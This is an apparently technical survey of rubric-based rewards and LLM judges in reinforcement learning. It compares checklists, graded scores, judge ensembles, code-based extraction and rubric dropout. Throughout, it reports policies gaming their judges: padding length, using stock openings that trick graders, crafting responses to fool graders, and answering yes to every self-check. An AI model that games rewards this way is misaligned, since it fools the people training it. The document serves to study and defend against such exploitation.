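Longer answers may also explain the higher scores. The two best models took about 10 seconds per response, compared with 6 for the model trained on the weighted sum, and the researchers link the extra time to longer responses. GPT-OSS-120B was the judge in both training and evaluation, so the higher scores do not show that the policy exploited the judge less. A clinician found 61% of 56 responses from one of the best models acceptable, but did not rate any from the other models.

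One of the two rewards also reintroduces a cutoff. It awards up to 15 points for the weighted share of criteria met and 5 more only if the response is perfect. If the judge rejects response A's advice about rest, the reward falls from 20 points to 12. This 8-point loss is 40% of the maximum, twice the percentage lost under the ordinary weighted sum.

RRT reduces ties without changing the judge's verdicts. With eight responses per prompt, Yazdani and colleagues found that the share of tied pairs fell from 5.8% to 3.6% on medical prompts and from 20.6% to 19.1% on science prompts. Fewer ties were not enough to improve training, though. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B on four datasets and compared the average share of rubric points earned:

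| Reward | Share of points |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 73.8% |
| DIVA | 73.1% |
| POW3R | 74.7% |
| RRT, difficulty taken from pass rates | 73.8% to 73.9% |
| RRT, difficulty and discrimination predicted from text | 75.2% to 75.5% |

The versions of RRT that used pass rates can also break ties, but they did no better than the weighted sum. The gain appeared only when the network predicted the parameters from the text. This gain may not generalise, because each condition had one training run, and with two other policies RRT and the weighted sum differed by at most 0.2 points in the share of criteria met.

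### Less random variance

When a judge samples its answers, using the probability of "yes" as the score gives the same average reward as hard verdicts, without the sampling noise. For ten borderline, independent criteria of equal weight, that noise has a standard deviation of 0.16 in the reward.

GRPO can undo the benefit of soft scores because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When the responses are otherwise equal, a drop of 0.02 then has the same effect as a drop of 0.2. Soft scores are also rarely identical, so equally good responses that would have tied now differ slightly, and the division enlarges those differences. The benefit remains when the responses differ in quality. In the earlier group with rewards from 1.0 to 0.3, a drop of 0.02 lowers the advantage of the response scored 0.7 from +0.22 to +0.14, whereas a hard "no" on the advice about rest lowers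 it to −0.54. Soft scores are therefore more useful with a version of GRPO that omits the division.

Splitting one judgment into several checks is another way to reduce noise. Dash and colleagues compared a checklist with a single yes/no verdict on the whole response, and measured how far the update from each was from an ideal update based on rewarding only complete success. If the errors on K checks are independent, the variance of their average is at most 1/(4K). However, partial credit adds a different error because it rewards incomplete responses.

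For a response that meets every requirement, the checklist is guaranteed to be at least as accurate if the judge recognises a met check at least as often as it recognises a fully correct response. For a response that fails, the guarantee requires

$$\big(1-q'+\alpha'\Delta\big)^2+\frac{1}{4K}\;\le\;1-q$$

q is the rate at which the judge correctly rejects failed responses, q′ is the same rate for unmet checks, and Δ is the share of checks that the failed response meets. The factor α′ is J from the earlier section, calculated for a single check. It is the fraction of the correct signal that remains after the judge's errors. With the error rates that Dash and colleagues measured for GPT-OSS-20B and a list of five checks, the condition holds for a failed response that meets two checks but not for one that meets three. Partial credit can therefore inflate the reward most for failed responses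 that are nearly complete.

The condition is stricter than necessary for GRPO in one respect, because GRPO subtracts the group mean and so cancels leniency that applies equally to every response. It also counts all partial credit as an error. That suits a task where only complete success matters, but a chest-pain answer that meets three criteria is better than one that meets none.

Measured error rates were lower with the checklist. GPT-OSS-20B correctly passed 87% of met checks but only 48% of fully correct responses, and J rose from 0.14 for whole responses to 0.59 for single checks. Part of the difference arises because the verdicts were compared with those of a program that checked formal rules. If a prompt asks for two science fiction books, a judge of the whole response might reject *1984* as political fiction, while the program only checks that the list has two items.

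In training, Dash and colleagues used GRPO on Command R7B, a small model from the company Cohere, and tested it on IFEval, whose instructions a program can check:

| Judge in training | Checklist | One verdict on the whole response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.2% | 80.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.0% | 85.6% |

The untrained model scored 73.9%. The checklist helped with the noisier judge and made no clear difference with the better one, which is consistent with the variance argument. The 3.4-point gain is only suggestive, because the test has 541 prompts and each score has a sampling error of about 1.6 points. Scoring by the share of checks passed also produces fewer ties than a single verdict, and the experiment cannot separate this effect from that of lower variance.

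Yazdani and colleagues' repeated verdicts from GPT-5.5 allow that separation. Averaged over three datasets, 54.1% of all pairs had different rewards and kept their order under the weighted sum, compared with 59.5% under RRT. With RRT, the share rose from 75.6% to 80.8% on medical prompts, almost entirely because more pairs kept their order, and from 25.4% to 34.7% on one science dataset, mostly because fewer pairs were tied. For these figures, RRT was fitted to 48 responses per prompt, six times as many as in a training group.

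The researchers then introduced errors into the verdicts in eight patterns, each with the same expected number of flips. They measured how closely the direction of the resulting advantages matched that of the error-free ones, on a scale where 100 means identical. The table shows RRT's average lead over the unweighted share of criteria met.

| Where the errors fell | RRT's lead |
|---|---|
| 30% of criteria, in both directions | +5.1 |
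| Criteria that separate responses least | +2.0 |
| Criteria with hedged wording | +1.4 |
| Criteria with the longest text | +1.3 |
| All criteria, undeserved credit only | +0.7 |
| All criteria, mixed errors | +0.1 |
| All criteria, in both directions | −0.8 |
| Undeserved credit, mostly for longer responses | −1.2 |

The comparison favours the plain score because the researchers calculated the error-free advantages from it. Without any errors, the plain score gets 100 by definition, and RRT gets between 95.6 and 99.1. RRT's small losses are therefore weak evidence against it, and its 5.1-point lead is more impressive.

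How well RRT limits exploitation still depends on the pattern of judge errors. An error on one criterion conflicts with the response's other verdicts, so RRT can give it less influence. But when a judge is lenient towards long responses, many verdicts on the same response rise together, which counts as evidence of high quality in RRT's model. A preference for a confident tone would have the same effect.

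POW3R and DIVA did worse than the plain score when errors fell on a fixed 30% of criteria. On medical prompts at the same error level, similarity was 55.7 for RRT, 49.7 for the plain score, 44.1 for POW3R and 38.8 for DIVA. Random flips make a criterion's verdicts vary more between responses, so a method that rewards variation can give the noisiest criteria more weight.

### What a third grade reveals

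Cole asks which changes in a policy someone could detect from the verdicts alone. If the threshold is 0.5 and every inner score's distance from it grows by half, 0.6 becomes 0.65 and 0.4 becomes 0.35. No verdict changes, so even a complete record of yes/no answers would not reveal the shift.

Cole's theorem assumes that the scores are normally distributed and the thresholds fixed. For yes/no verdicts, two sets of scores then give the same joint distribution of verdicts exactly when they differ by such a stretch, which can have a different size for each criterion. With three or more grades, no stretch can stay hidden. The reason is that a pass rate fixes only one combination of the mean μ and the standard deviation σ:

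$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{pass rate})=\frac{\mu-\tau}{\sigma}$$

If half the responses pass a threshold of 0.5, the mean is 0.5 but the standard deviation could be anything. If 16% also pass a second threshold at 0.7, the standard deviation must be 0.2.

Cole tested this with a judge that graded answers to MATH and SciBench, two sets of mathematics and science problems, on seven criteria. After fitting the model to 8,192 early responses from each set, Cole stretched one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5. None of the 14 stretches changed the yes/no distribution. With three grades, a test on 1,024 responses detected each stretch at least 96.5% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate. The test used the exact distributions before and after each stretch, which a real monitor would have to estimate.

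A stretch does not change any yes/no verdict, so a yes/no reward gives the policy no incentive to produce one. The theorem therefore supports using three grades for monitoring. Cole did not compare training on yes/no rewards with training on graded ones, so the experiments do not directly show any of the three benefits.

Detecting a change is also less useful if nobody can tell whether it is an improvement. Cole models ordinary improvement as a change in one shared quality that affects all the criteria. This model roughly fit training on MATH and SciBench, but on HealthBench it predicted the verdicts less accurately than assuming no change. Cole suggests that performance on varied medical tasks may improve separately on each criterion. The theorem about stretches does not depend on this model, but a monitor for medical rubrics would need a different model of ordinary improvement.

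If a writing style raises each criterion's score in proportion to how much that criterion depends on the shared quality, the scores are identical to those of a better model on every scale. Cole constructed two sets of scores with identical rewards and tables of graded verdicts, although their predicted accuracy differed by 18 percentage points. Four searches through responses from ordinary training found no exact case of this. Cole recommends using at least three grades, together with outside evidence such as correct answers, an independent judge or a person reading the responses.

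### Less exploitation

A soft score can increase the effect of a judge's bias toward certain wording. In the earlier example, the biased judge credited "sit down and rest" 90% of the time and "seated and still" 60% of the time. A hard verdict at temperature zero would credit both, since both probabilities are above 0.5, so the reward would not favour either phrase. A soft score gives 0.9 to one and 0.6 to the other, a difference of 0.06 in the reward every time. Near the 0.5 threshold, a soft score reduces the effect instead. Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 differ by a full point under hard verdicts but only a tenth of a point under soft scores.

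Experiments give little reason to expect graded scores to reduce exploitation overall. Liu, Yu and colleagues used expected ratings from 0 to 9 in their study of reasoning judges, and their policies exploited every judge that did not reason. Encouragingly, the median response with RRT was shorter than with the weighted sum in all 12 combinations of policy and dataset, so the policy may have relied less on adding material. Yazdani and colleagues did not check this with a more trustworthy judge.

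Partial credit also does not protect training when the policy acts as its own judge. Dash and colleagues found that a model trained this way learned to answer yes to almost every check, and its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. They added training on correctly labelled verdicts and a penalty for yes answers on responses that had failed at least one check. With these changes, the best version reached 77.0% after 100 steps.

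### The case for yes or no

Yang (2026), in *Physics-R1*, argues that partial credit can create the exploitation it is meant to prevent. Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems with two rewards. The binary one was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The other added as much as 0.45 for a properly marked answer, valid units and well-formed fractions, and subtracted 0.25 for violating a conservation law. A program calculated both rewards. The optimiser was GSPO, which normalises rewards within a group the same way GRPO does.

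In Yang's worked example, four of eight responses are correct and earn 1.0 under both rewards. The four wrong ones earn 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 and 0 under partial credit. Recalculating from these rewards gives the best-formatted wrong answer an advantage of −0.45, compared with −1 under the binary reward. If a group contained only the four wrong answers, they would all tie under the binary reward, but partial credit would give the best-formatted one an advantage of +1.23, and training would reinforce a wrong answer for its formatting. Yang found that partial credit changed the order of 14.3% of pairs within groups, and 87% of those changes were among wrong answers.

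After 60 training steps, the binary reward led on three of four open-ended tests:

| Test | Binary | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| PhysReason | 32.2% | 23.3% |
| PhysOlym-A | 25.6% | 19.2% |
| OlympiadBench-Physics | 45.4% | 40.5% |
| PhysUniBench | 37.0% | 37.7% |

This comparison used one random seed. On PhysReason, two other binary runs scored about 11 points higher than the binary run used here, so chance alone could produce a gap of 8.9 points. The PhysOlym-A result is more reliable because the three binary runs there had a standard deviation of only 1.7 points.

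The argument applies less directly to a medical rubric, because partial credit is safer when each part is useful on its own. Advice to call an ambulance is useful even if the reply omits rest, whereas valid units have no value in a wrong physics answer. A safety disclaimer that a model can attach to any answer is closer to Yang's formatting points.

Another argument for yes/no questions is that judges answer them more consistently. *AutoChecklist* (2026), a software toolkit for generating and scoring checklists, recommends them to avoid the subjectivity of rating scales. CheckEval, an early example by Lee and colleagues (2024), builds a checklist by splitting, varying and filtering broad criteria, according to *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges* (2025). However, *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that checklists did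 not improve every evaluation.

*JudgeSense* compared each judge with itself under two wordings, rather than with other judges. Merging its five-point ratings into two classes cut the loss of agreement from 18.1 points to 7.4. But higher agreement does not make the reward steadier. If all disagreements on the five-point scale were by one point, as most were, rewording would move the graded score by about 4.5% of its range on average and the two-class score by 7.4%. The average squared change would be more than six times as large with two classes.

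## Several judges in place of one

Graded scores come from the same judge as hard verdicts, so they keep that judge's bias toward certain wordings. Averaging in a second judge's scores would weaken this bias if the second judge doesn't share it. How much averaging improves the reward depends on which errors the judges share.

### What averaging removes

The gradient argument split a judge's score into true quality, an error that depends on the text, and a random error. With several judges, the error that depends on the text has two parts: a preference c that all the judges share, and a preference b that belongs to one judge. Judge j gives response y the score

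$$s_j(y) = q(y) + c(y) + b_j(y) + \varepsilon_j$$

If the three errors are independent, with variances σ_c², σ_b² and σ_ε², and each of K judges scores the response m times, the average has an error variance of

$$\sigma_c^2 + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{mK}$$

More calls to the same judge reduce only the random error. More judges also reduce the error from each judge's own preferences, but neither reduces the error from preferences the judges share. Suppose that one call has an error with a standard deviation of 0.10, and that 40% of its variance comes from shared preferences, 40% from the judge's own preferences and 20% from random variation.

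| Scores averaged | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|
| One judge, one call | 0.100 |
| One judge, five calls | 0.092 |
| One judge, unlimited calls | 0.089 |
| Five judges, one call each | 0.072 |
| Unlimited judges | 0.063 |

Studies of real judges usually report the correlation ρ between two judges' errors, which is 0.4 in this example. If each judge's error has variance σ², the mean of K judges has variance

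$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K}\,\big(1+(K-1)\rho\big)$$

so K judges are worth K/(1 + (K−1)ρ) independent ones. The same formula limited the benefit of long rubrics. With a correlation of 0.4, five judges are worth 1.9 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than 2.5.

The biased judge in the earlier example credited "sit down and rest" 30 percentage points more often than "seated and still", a difference of 0.06 in the reward. Averaging its scores with those of a judge that treats the phrases alike halves the difference to 0.03. Averaging with a judge that has the opposite preference cancels the difference, and averaging with one that has the same preference leaves it at 0.06. Averaging repeated calls to the biased judge also leaves it at 0.06 but reduces the noise, so the policy can learn the preference more reliably.

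Taking a majority vote over repeated calls can even enlarge a judge's preference for one wording, because the vote turns the pass rate back into a yes/no verdict. If a judge passes one phrase 55% of the time and another 45%, the majority of 11 calls passes them 63% and 37% of the time, so the gap grows from 10 points to about 27. Eleven calls is a realistic number. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which studied comparisons between two responses, a majority vote needed 11 calls on average to match the verdict of 50 calls with 95% probability.

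### How similar judges' errors are

A judge called repeatedly on the same comparison mostly makes the same mistakes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled judges up to five times on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons. Errors correlated across calls at 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. Five calls were therefore equivalent to about 1.0 independent judgments from Qwen3 and 1.3 to 1.4 from MiniMax. The smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time with one call, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

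Scores vary more between judge models than between repeated runs of one model. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found that scores from three judges varied two to four times as much as scores from ten runs of one judge. Some of this variation is harmless in training. On one measure, Mistral Large 3's scores averaged 0.898 and GPT-4o mini's averaged 0.823, but GRPO cancels a constant difference in leniency when one judge scores the whole group.

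*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much independent information a panel provides. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer for each of 1,000 items was the majority choice of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could raise the figure to only about 2.6, and five judges already provide 1.96. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

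The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would be predicted to reach about 94%. On two similar datasets and a set of response comparisons, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. However, finding the best member requires correct answers to check against, which a training team may not have. Weighting the judges by accuracy or by estimated error patterns closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that predicted for independent judges.

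Some of these shared errors may be reasonable answers to ambiguous questions. If people split 51 to 49, nine judges that choose the less popular answer all count as wrong. But ambiguity does not explain most of the result, since the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. Rewording the prompt for Kohli's judges also made little difference, leaving them worth 2.17, though this does not show how many individual verdicts flipped.

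Training compares responses to the same prompt, so judging errors cancel when a difficult prompt causes them equally for every response. Judges that compare two responses work more like this, and their errors can be even more alike. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three together gave as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Choosing models from different companies did not help, because their errors were about as correlated as those of models from the same company.

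Mixing strong and weak models added independence. Six frontier models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small open models raised this to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models from different companies. Weak judges' mistakes differ from those of strong judges partly because weak judges make more mistakes.

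The error in a panel's combined score is a better guide to its value as a reward than its majority accuracy, because training uses the combined score. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) graded 80 chatbot conversations on six criteria. A panel of three model families chose the correct grade 57.1% of the time, compared with 60.4% for its best member. However, the panel's combined scores had a slightly smaller typical error, 0.200 compared with 0.213. Each configuration ran once, so chance could explain either difference.

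A plain average also gives more weight to a judge whose scores vary widely. If one judge rates a group's responses between 0.2 and 1.0 and another between 0.7 and 0.9, the first largely determines the order. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to combine ten judges, each with a rubric for a different quality. The network explained 58% of the variation in simulated human ratings, compared with 50% for the plain average and 35% for the best single judge. Fitted linear scaling alone reached 54%. Because the ten rubrics differed, the advantage over a single judge is only weak evidence that combining judges with the same rubric would help.

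Wording that fools one judge can fool others. Gupta and Joshi describe tests in which a single symbol or a stock opening such as "Thought Process:" led judges to accept wrong answers. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted such responses 80.6% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8% and GPT-4o 14.6%. Averaging the three verdicts would still give such a response 54% of the credit. Requiring all three to agree would credit it at most 14.6% of the time, but would reject more responses that deserve credit.

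### Training on two judges

Combining reward models was an early defence against reward hacking. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that it reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the reward models had similar error patterns. Gupta and Joshi's survey of work up to September 2026 lists combining language-model judges as untested in reinforcement learning.

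Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Judging the Judges*. They used GRPO to train the small model Qwen3-4B-Base on the medical and science prompts from *Rubrics as Rewards*, with eight responses per prompt and 100 training steps. Each judge read the whole rubric and returned one rating rather than separate yes/no verdicts. The researchers trained with each of five judges alone and then with two pairs of judges.

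Their method, RaRE (Rubrics as Rewards with Ensembles), has two parts. The soft-Likert reward uses the probabilities that a judge assigns to the ratings 1 to 5. From these it computes the expected rating E and the variance V, and gives the judge a confidence weight c:

$$c_j = \frac{1}{1+V_j}, \qquad r = \frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{\sum_j c_j E_j}{\sum_j c_j}$$

Suppose one judge gives 90% probability to a rating of 4 and 10% to 5, while another splits evenly between 2 and 4. Their expected ratings are 4.1 and 3.0, and their weights are 0.92 and 0.50. The reward is 0.74, compared with 0.71 for an unweighted average. The weight reflects confidence rather than accuracy, so a judge that is certain gets more influence even when it is wrong.

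The other part is a filter for responses on which the judges disagree. If two judges' ratings differ by more than a set share of the scale, usually 30%, the response receives the mean reward of the responses that remain. Its advantage is then zero, so it has no direct effect on the update, but filtering it still changes the other responses' advantages. In the earlier group with rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, filtering out the last response changes the advantages from 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 to 1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0. The response with a reward of 0.5 is penalised much more because the only worse response no longer counts.

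The table shows scores on HealthBench's English conversations. GPT-4o-mini graded the responses for the main results, and GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family, regraded some of them.

| Training reward | Score | 95% interval | Score from GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.257 | 0.246–0.267 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 | 0.286–0.307 | 0.285 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.309 | 0.299–0.320 | 0.290 |
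| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.322 | 0.312–0.332 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | 0.328–0.349 | 0.332 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 | 0.329–0.349 | 0.308 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 | 0.297–0.317 | – |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, average and filter | 0.347 | 0.337–0.357 | 0.322 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, soft-Likert | 0.330 | 0.320–0.339 | – |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, soft-Likert and filter | 0.364 | 0.353–0.374 | 0.355 |

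With the same rubrics, changing the judge changed the score by 4.3 points. Plain averaging scored between its two judges used alone, closer to the worse one. The soft-Likert reward without the filter scored lower than either of its judges alone. Only the filtered versions beat the best single judge, and the full combination did so by 2.5 points.

Scores from the second grader, GLM-5.3-Flash, support that last result more than the others. The full combination still leads DeepSeek alone by 2.3 points, but the filtered average of Gemini and DeepSeek drops below DeepSeek alone. The policy trained on GPT-4o-mini's ratings loses 3.1 points, which suggests that it had partly adapted to GPT-4o-mini, which was also the first grader.

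Other comparisons raise doubts about the filter. When GPT-4o-mini alone supplied the reward and DeepSeek only identified disagreements, the score was 0.342, barely above the 0.339 without filtering. With ordinary integer ratings from DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, the filtered pair reached only 0.295, well below either judge alone. The filter did help with integer ratings from Gemini and DeepSeek, so although it may work better with the finer soft-Likert ratings, it does not always need them.

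Variation between training runs could explain some of these contradictions. The HealthBench intervals account for the choice of test conversations but not for chance differences between training runs. On a sample of 1,000 conversations, the model trained on the average of Gemini's and DeepSeek's ratings scored 0.314 without a filter, 0.330 with the filter threshold at 30% and 0.273 at 35%. The 35% filter removed only 2% of responses, so the four-point loss relative to no filter is hard to attribute to filtering. Replacing the confidence weight with the probability of the judge's most likely rating lowered RaRE's score on this sample from 0.336 to 0.214, below the untrained model's 0.266.

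The science results are weaker. On half of GPQA Diamond, averaged over five training runs, single judges produced accuracies from 0.345 to 0.406. The plain average of Gemini and DeepSeek gave 0.363, and soft-Likert with DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini gave 0.372 without the filter and 0.412 with it. Liu and colleagues report that the lead over the best single judge is not statistically significant. They also tested one trained model per reward on all 198 questions, with the answer choices in ten different orders:

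| Training reward | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 37.0% | 36.0–37.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 36.1% | 34.7–37.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 37.3% | 35.4–39.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38.0% | 36.7–39.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.4% | 37.0–39.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.4% | 37.3–39.5 |
| RaRE | 39.3% | 37.6–41.1 |

### What the filter catches

In four additional runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model, the filter removed about a quarter of 25,600 responses. GPT-4o-mini had rated 99.6% of the removed responses higher than the DeepSeek model had. Filtering out these disagreements therefore stops the policy from earning reward for text that only GPT-4o-mini, the more lenient judge, accepts.

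In one case, the rubric required a response to state that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. The response argued that overriding the refusal could be justified. GPT-4o-mini still gave the response 4.99 out of 5, while DeepSeek gave it 1.96. The filter set the response's advantage to zero, so training neither reinforced nor discouraged it. DeepSeek's rating alone would probably have discouraged it. Liu and colleagues warn that the filter can discard a correct safety objection in this way.

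Errors that both judges make pass through the filter. On HealthBench conversations about real emergencies, like the chest-pain question, the untrained model scored 0.381, and all seven trained models in the comparison scored lower. The model trained with RaRE lost 3.4 points, and the model trained with DeepSeek as the only judge lost 1.1. The judges may have missed the same faults, or the rubrics may not have covered them.

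The experiment did not test rewording, so it does not show how much of the credit the filter blocked depended on phrasing. Running the rephrasing test described earlier with both judges would measure this. Training also covered only 6,400 responses over 100 steps, which may be too few to show whether two judges delay exploitation. In the longer runs with a weak judge, the reference reward began to fall only after step 250.

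### Response length under different judges

Liu and colleagues recorded response lengths on the sample of 1,000 conversations, where they cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, or about 4,000 characters.

| Training reward | Score | Mean characters | Reached the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.266 | 1,610 | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.310 | 3,016 | 16.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.296 | 3,869 | 42.9% |
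| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.317 | 4,260 | 76.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.208 | 4,742 | 97.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini with length penalty | 0.314 | 1,815 | 0.2% |

Training against each judge in the table made responses at least 1.9 times as long. The judges seem to share a bias toward longer responses, although rubrics that mostly reward added content would have the same effect. In either case, averaging the judges' scores cannot remove the effect. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a length penalty brought the policy's responses back almost to their original length and raised its score, partly because the length limit no longer cut off its answers.

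The limit also changes which judge seems best. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B as judge scored 0.322 in the main test, which allowed up to 8,192 tokens, but only 0.208 here, which is below the untrained model's score.

Training with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights, also kept answers short, at 1,629 characters with the GPT-4o-mini reward. The choice of reward then made no visible difference to the score, which was 0.295 with GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, and the filtered pair of Gemini and DeepSeek. Part of an ensemble's apparent benefit may therefore depend on how much training allows the policy to change.

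### More calls, more judges or a better judge

The earlier training step needed 120 verdicts per prompt. Using three judges would raise that to 360, and getting each verdict 11 times from one judge would raise it to 1,320. Rao and Callison-Burch paid about $12 for one judge to grade criteria separately over 50 training steps, so three judges at the same price would cost about $36. Rating the whole response at once is cheaper. RaRE's two judges cost $4.46 in total for the 6,400 responses, but calling them one after the other raised the median wait for a batch of rewards from 1.0 to 2.1 seconds.

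A few judges give most of the benefit. In tests on sentiment and toxicity, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that two judges reduced bias and that using more than three added little. At Kohli's correlation of 0.391, two judges are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones, three to 1.7 and five to 2.0.

Liu and colleagues also trained with GPT-4o as the only judge, which cost $18.42 and gave a HealthBench score of 0.335. RaRE did better for a quarter of the price. However, GPT-4o is a poor test of what a stronger judge can do, because the policy trained with it was worse than the one trained with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini when GLM-5.3-Flash graded them.

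The weak and strong judges that Mahmoud and colleagues compared allow a fairer estimate. GPT-4o-mini agreed with their reference panel on 76% to 82% of verdicts, and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%. If three judges were each right 79% of the time and their errors were independent, their majority would be right 89% of the time. Passing 92% would take five such judges, and more if their errors were correlated. One better judge is simpler, unless it costs several times as much as a weak one.

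Rotating judges could provide some of the benefit of a panel with only one judge call per response. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in evaluation, not training, by measuring how often a ranking of five models had a different winner from the full panel's ranking. With five calls per question, the winner differed in 51% of samples with one fixed judge, 27% when all five judges rated the same answer, and 20% when the judges rotated over five answers. In GRPO, the same judge would have to rate every response in a group, changing only between prompts, or responses that happened to get a lenient judge would gain an advantage. Over many prompts, the judges' individual preferences would average out, but any preference they shared would remain. Each response would also have only one rating, so a filter could not check whether judges agreed on it.

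As another saving, Rao and Callison-Burch suggest calling extra judges only when the first has low confidence. This would catch borderline verdicts but miss confident mistakes. GPT-4o-mini's score of 4.99 for the bone-marrow answer means it gave nearly all the probability to a rating of 5, so this rule would not have called DeepSeek.

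## Changing the rubric and the way checks are run

Adding judges doesn't correct errors that all of them make or supply criteria that the rubric lacks. Other remedies keep a single judge and change how it checks each criterion, how its verdicts are combined, or how the criteria are worded.

### Checking extracted values with code

Suppose a criterion requires the response to give Japan's emergency number. A trainer can have a model copy out the number from the response and use ordinary code to compare it with 119, instead of asking a judge for a verdict. If the model finds the number, the phrasing around it doesn't affect the verdict.

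RLR3, the method in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, does this for questions about images. An extractor model takes the question, the response and the criterion, and returns a value such as a time or an option letter. Code compares the value with a target that the extractor never receives, so the extractor can't copy the right answer. When code can't check a criterion, a judge model scores the response on it as 0, 0.5 or 1. Neither model receives the image, because a model that could work out the answer from the image might credit a response that never states it.

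The researchers tested this design on 1,000 deliberately faulty responses, 250 of each kind. The table shows how often each version gave undeserved credit.

| Version | No final answer | Irrelevant | Wrong but plausible | Written to fool the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RLR3 | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Image visible | 14.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Nothing hidden | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
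| No code check | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

All four versions were 94.6% to 95.3% accurate on ordinary responses, so a routine accuracy test would have missed these differences. Extraction reduces errors that a policy could exploit, but many remain, and a policy can mislead an extractor too. On the responses written to fool the grader, RLR3 wrongly credited 21.4% of the criteria checked by code and 13.7% of those left to the judge.

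Models trained with RLR3 on three different training sets averaged 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 across 15 benchmarks, compared with 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 for models trained with a reward based only on the final answer. The untrained model averaged 73.5. It is unknown how much extraction contributed, because RLR3 also added rubrics and a different way of combining scores, and no training run replaced the code with a judge while keeping everything else the same. The researchers also used the same 15 benchmarks to pick each run's best checkpoint.

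### Code is sensitive to form too

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four widely used checkers of mathematics answers. Xin rewrote 4,990 correct answers without changing their mathematical meaning, so every rejection was an error. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites they are supposed to handle. Two settings of the same software library gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the rewrites.

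Trivial differences in spacing and punctuation caused 93% of the failures under the library's default setting, which accepted a fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. Other mismatches are harder to fix. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) gives the example of 0.5π and 90°, which are equivalent in geometry but which hand-written rules can fail to match.

One checker also accepted wrong answers. It allows a difference of one part in 10,000, so it rejected every off-by-one answer when the correct value was below 10,000 and accepted every one it judged when the correct value was 10,000 or more.

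These programs make the same mistake whenever they check the same answer, so a policy can learn their mistakes. Xin trained no models, but in experiments by Egashira and colleagues, crediting near misses did much more harm than refusing a common format, which did little. Rejecting an answer because of a full stop would therefore probably do little lasting harm, while a generous tolerance could do a lot.

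### Leaving out random criteria

*Rubric Dropout* removes a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every training step but keeps at least three. All responses to a prompt share the same reduced rubric, since GRPO would otherwise compare scores from different tests. If the chest-pain rubric loses the criterion on rest, responses A and B both earn 8/8 and the changed verdict has no effect on that step. The changed verdict still has its usual effect on steps that keep the criterion, so dropout gives little protection against random flips.

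The method targets shortcuts that earn the same points at every step, but its theoretical support is limited. Randomly leaving out a share f of the criteria multiplies every average advantage by 1 − f before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so deserved and undeserved leads shrink equally. Only the noise depends on how many criteria produce the lead. If f is one half, a 4-point lead shrinks to 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2 if it comes from one criterion and 1 if it comes from four criteria worth a point each. The researchers suggest that this noise slows shortcuts that depend on one criterion, but they call this explanation an intuition.

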